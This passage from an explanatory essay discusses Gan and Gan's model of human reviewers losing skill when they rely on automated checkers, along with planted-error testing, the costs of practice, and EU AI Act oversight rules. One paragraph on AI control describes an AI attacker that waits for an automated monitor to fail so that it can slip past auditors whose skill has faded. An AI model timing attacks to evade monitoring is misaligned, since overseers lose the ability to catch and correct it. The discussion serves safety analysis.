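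Managers in this model cut practice even though they foresee the loss of skill and bear the full loss from every missed error, so complacency does not explain their choice. The strong checker makes the organisation safer on average. Over a long history that includes interruptions, reviewers with the strong checker miss 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for those with the weak checker. But during interruptions they miss 41.3%, compared with 23.0%. An organisation that only wants to minimise its average losses is therefore right to accept weaker reviewers.

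An organisation that can't tolerate a bad interruption needs a minimum standard, such as requiring that reviewers can always catch at least half of errors without the checker. With the weak and medium checkers, the organisation already keeps enough skill to meet this standard. With the strong checker, meeting it raises costs by about 15%, but the total is still less than half the total with the weak checker. On these assumptions, setting the standard costs much less than giving up the strong checker.

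Employers who don't pay for all the harm they cause will keep even less skill. With the medium checker, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm keeps a *K* of 0.57 instead of 2.46, and its detection rate at the start of an interruption falls from 50% to 23%. This is the usual economic argument for liability or regulation.

All these figures come from simulations, and Gan and Gan chose the costs, the rate of skill loss and the frequency of failures for illustration. A "period" has no fixed length. The mechanism is more credible than the numbers, but it also depends on assumptions. If expertise helps people interpret the checker's output, a better checker could make expertise more valuable instead of less. The model also assumes that people combine their own evidence with the checker's perfectly, but in most of the experiments on AI advice, people did not. The strong checker would catch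 about 99.1% of errors by itself, so a reviewer who combined the evidence even slightly badly could make the result worse.

In the model, everybody also notices the interruption, but someone who overrides a wrong recommendation usually has to do it while the machine appears to be working normally. The 21.5% is therefore not an estimate of how many wrong recommendations people would catch, although someone with too little skill to find errors alone will also have trouble recognising them in a machine's output.

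### Training that starts too late

Retraining people only after the machine fails may leave an employer without the skills it needs, because training takes time and skills continue to fade in the meantime. Gan and Gan give an example in which reviewers need a skill level of 1, keep 90% of their skill from one period to the next, and get no benefit from new training until four periods after the failure. Reviewers who start at exactly 1 fall to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729, so they meet the requirement only in the first period.

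To still have 1 in the fourth period, they must start with

$$\frac{1}{0.9^3} \approx 1.372.$$

Reviewers' skill over the four periods is then 1.372, 1.235, 1.111 and 1.000. The organisation needs to start with 37% more skill than the task requires to last until the training takes effect. The reserve it needs grows quickly with the delay. If training took eight periods instead of four, reviewers would need to start at about 2.09.

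The requirement is smaller if newly trained staff are already due to arrive, if the failure ends sooner, or if people regain their skill by working without the machine. A radiologist who used to read scans alone seems likely to regain it this way. Someone who never learned to read them alone is much less likely to gain the skill this way and may need years of training.

### Measuring skill with planted errors

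A minimum number of practice hours or shifts doesn't measure whether people can still find errors. Gan and Gan propose testing them. The tester plants known errors in work that experts have already verified, mixes these cases with clean ones, and asks reviewers to judge some with the checker and others without it. The tester also has to count false alarms.

The organisation should also test the checker alone on the same cases. In the model, d′ squared for people with the checker should equal their unaided d′ squared plus the checker's own. For example, reviewers with the medium checker catch 50% of errors without it and 91.1% with it, which correspond to d′ squared values of 2.71 and 8.96. The difference, 6.25, is the checker's own d′ squared. If they caught only 80% with it, their d′ squared would be 6.18, so they would be gaining 3.48 from the checker instead of 6.25. They might be deferring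 to it when they should trust themselves, or they might detect mostly the same things as the checker. The test cannot separate these causes, but either would make the human check less valuable.

Retesting the checker on recent work can also reveal a failure nobody has noticed. For example, programmers may start using a new kind of code that the checker handles badly. Staff who had to take over would find the work unfamiliar too, so testing them only on familiar cases would overstate their ability.

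These tests need many cases. With 100 errors and 100 clean cases, the standard error is about 0.25 for the medium organisation's d′ and about 0.8 for d′ squared. That is precise enough to distinguish its reviewers, whose d′ squared is 2.71, from reviewers who can catch 90% of errors, whose d′ squared is 8.56. It is far too imprecise to detect the 0.37 that the medium organisation's reviewers would lose from d′ squared in one period without practice or training. If 20 reviewers took the test before and after that period, all on different cases, the standard error of the average change in d′ squared would still be about 0.25. Each round of testing would need 4,000 cases, so most employers would have to wait for a larger change or combine results over several years.

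Planted errors also test reviewers only on the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. Reviewers who know that half the cases contain errors will probably look harder than they do on an ordinary day. Mixing a few planted errors into normal work would reduce this problem, but precise results would take even longer.

An organisation could find out whether the machine caused a loss of skill by introducing it to teams in random order and repeatedly testing all of them without it. Gan and Gan recommend this design, along with a separate randomised test of whether extra training prevents the loss. The Polish colonoscopy study lacked such a comparison.

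### What practice costs

Practice takes time, and it can also make today's work worse. Suppose that a reviewer handles a share *r* of real cases without the machine in order to keep the skill. Let *s* be the reviewer's accuracy on those cases. On the others, let $A_1$ be the accuracy of the reviewer and machine together if the reviewer keeps the skill, and $A_0$ their accuracy if the skill fades. Practice raises overall accuracy only if

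$$(1-r)A_1 + rs > A_0, \quad\text{or}\quad r < \frac{A_1 - A_0}{A_1 - s}.$$

Suppose a machine is right 90% of the time and a reviewer working alone is right 80% of the time. If practice on unaided cases keeps the reviewer catching 60% of the machine's errors instead of 50%, and the reviewer needlessly overrides 5% of right recommendations either way, accuracy with the machine is 91.5% with practice and 90.5% without it. The reviewer can then handle up to about 9% of cases alone before overall accuracy falls below 90.5%. If the machine is right 98% of the time and needless overrides are 1%, the limit is about 1% of cases, because there are fewer errors to catch and working alone lowers accuracy by more. These catch rates are invented, since no experiment has measured how much regular practice raises them.

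This is a good argument against practising on live cases without the help of a very accurate machine, but there are other ways to practise. A radiologist can read old mammograms whose outcomes are known, or read today's mammogram before opening the AI's result. Both take time, but neither deprives a patient of the machine's help. Gan and Gan cite a meta-analysis in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific medical skills better than traditional clinical training. Whether simulated cases can replace the variety of ordinary work probably depends on the task.

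A stronger argument against keeping the skill is that other safeguards may be cheaper. The organisation with the strong checker could keep the weak one as a backup. When the strong checker fails, adding the backup's *G* of 2.25 to the reviewers' 0.73 would raise detection from 21.5% to about 53% without extra practice. This works only if the backup does not fail at the same time and tends to miss different errors from the reviewers.

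The organisation could also become more cautious during a failure. If reviewers hold back 20% of sound changes instead of 5%, the same people catch 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5%. At the extreme, they could hold back every change until the checker is working again. A software company can often postpone an update for a week and a clinic can rebook a routine scan, but an aircraft in flight or a patient with a suspected stroke can't wait.

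### Where practice pays and where it does not

The case for keeping the skill is strongest where the work can't stop and a failure may last longer than it takes to bring in help. It is also strong where people have information the machine lacks, because skill then improves decisions every day. For example, a call screener who can judge a family's full history is useful even when the risk score is working. Skill is worth much less where the machine is far more accurate than the person, both tend to miss the same cases, and there is time to wait for another check.

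The length of failures matters as well as their frequency. The medium checker in the illustration is down 20% of the time. If each failure is independent of the last, a first unit of skill has a benefit of 2.46 whether or not the checker is working. If failures tend to persist, the benefit is 1.98 while the checker works and 4.38 once it has failed. An employer who knows only that a system is available 80% of the time can't tell whether its failures tend to persist.

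Averages are also a poor guide if someone can choose when errors occur. Gan and Gan apply this to AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they try to cause harm. In some control schemes, a weaker but trusted model selects suspicious outputs for people to audit, and researchers assume that an audit always uncovers an attack. If the auditors lose skill, the scheme becomes less safe even if nothing else changes. An attacker could also wait until the automated monitor fails. When a failure follows a long period of normal operation, the organisation with the strong checker initially misses 78.5% of errors, far more than its average. Catching 99% of attacks at that moment would take more than six times the skill that the medium organisation keeps, so delays and backup checks would have to provide much of the protection.

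Even where machines are clearly better, someone has to be able to check that they still are. Planted-error tests need experts who can verify the cases without the machine. This is a good reason to keep a smaller group of reviewers fully practised, but not every reviewer. A hospital network might need only a few radiologists who regularly read scans without AI, as long as they see enough varied cases and the network tests them too.

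### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires overseers to be competent but sets no minimum amount of practice. In Gan and Gan's summary of the two main provisions, Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively and remain aware of automation bias, and Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Mitchell and colleagues add that, under the Act, overseers should be able to watch for anomalies, interpret outputs, and override or disregard them.

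These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

A duty to assign a competent person does not settle how that person should stay competent. A hospital could appoint a radiologist with 15 years' experience in 2027 and reasonably say it had complied. If she then spent five years mostly confirming the AI's results, Article 26 would not specify how many scans she should read alone, how often the hospital should test her, or what it should do if she failed. A lawyer could argue that competence is a continuing requirement, so the hospital must retrain or replace her if she loses it. But neither the hospital nor a regulator would know she had lost it without testing her unaided. Mitchell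 and colleagues similarly complain that oversight rules in general describe what overseers must do but include little about whether they realistically can.

Regulators could let the required number of unaided cases vary by profession. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Training, examination, and proficiency program* section, part of a newer set of rules for commercial reactors, sets no fixed number of shifts. It requires the plant's owner to design a programme in which operators do the job "as needed to maintain proficiency", with steps to restore proficiency when they lose it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must approve the programme. Operators must also take an examination at least every 24 months, and anyone who fails must stop work until they retrain and pass. A similar rule for AI oversight would let a hospital and an intelligence agency set different amounts of practice, but both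 would have to show that their amount was enough.

Ben Green doubts that oversight duties protect people at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argues that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies demand, and that the policies then do harm by making faulty or controversial algorithms seem acceptable. An agency can point to the person who makes the final decision, and blame that person when something goes wrong, without fixing the algorithm or asking whether it should have used one. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review and approve these justifications before the agency adopted the system.

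Green's claim about what people can do is somewhat too pessimistic, since the call screeners in Allegheny County did reject mistaken flags more often than correct ones. But his objection to the policies still holds even if some reviewers succeed, because an agency can satisfy the law without finding out whether its reviewers help. A practice floor would have the same weakness if regulators only counted hours, as the FAA's unmeasured advice suggests. Planted-error tests could provide some of the evidence Green asks for. If the tests showed that reviewers caught almost none of the machine's errors, the agency could train them, add another safeguard or stop using the system for those decisions, but it could no longer cite the reviewers as protection.
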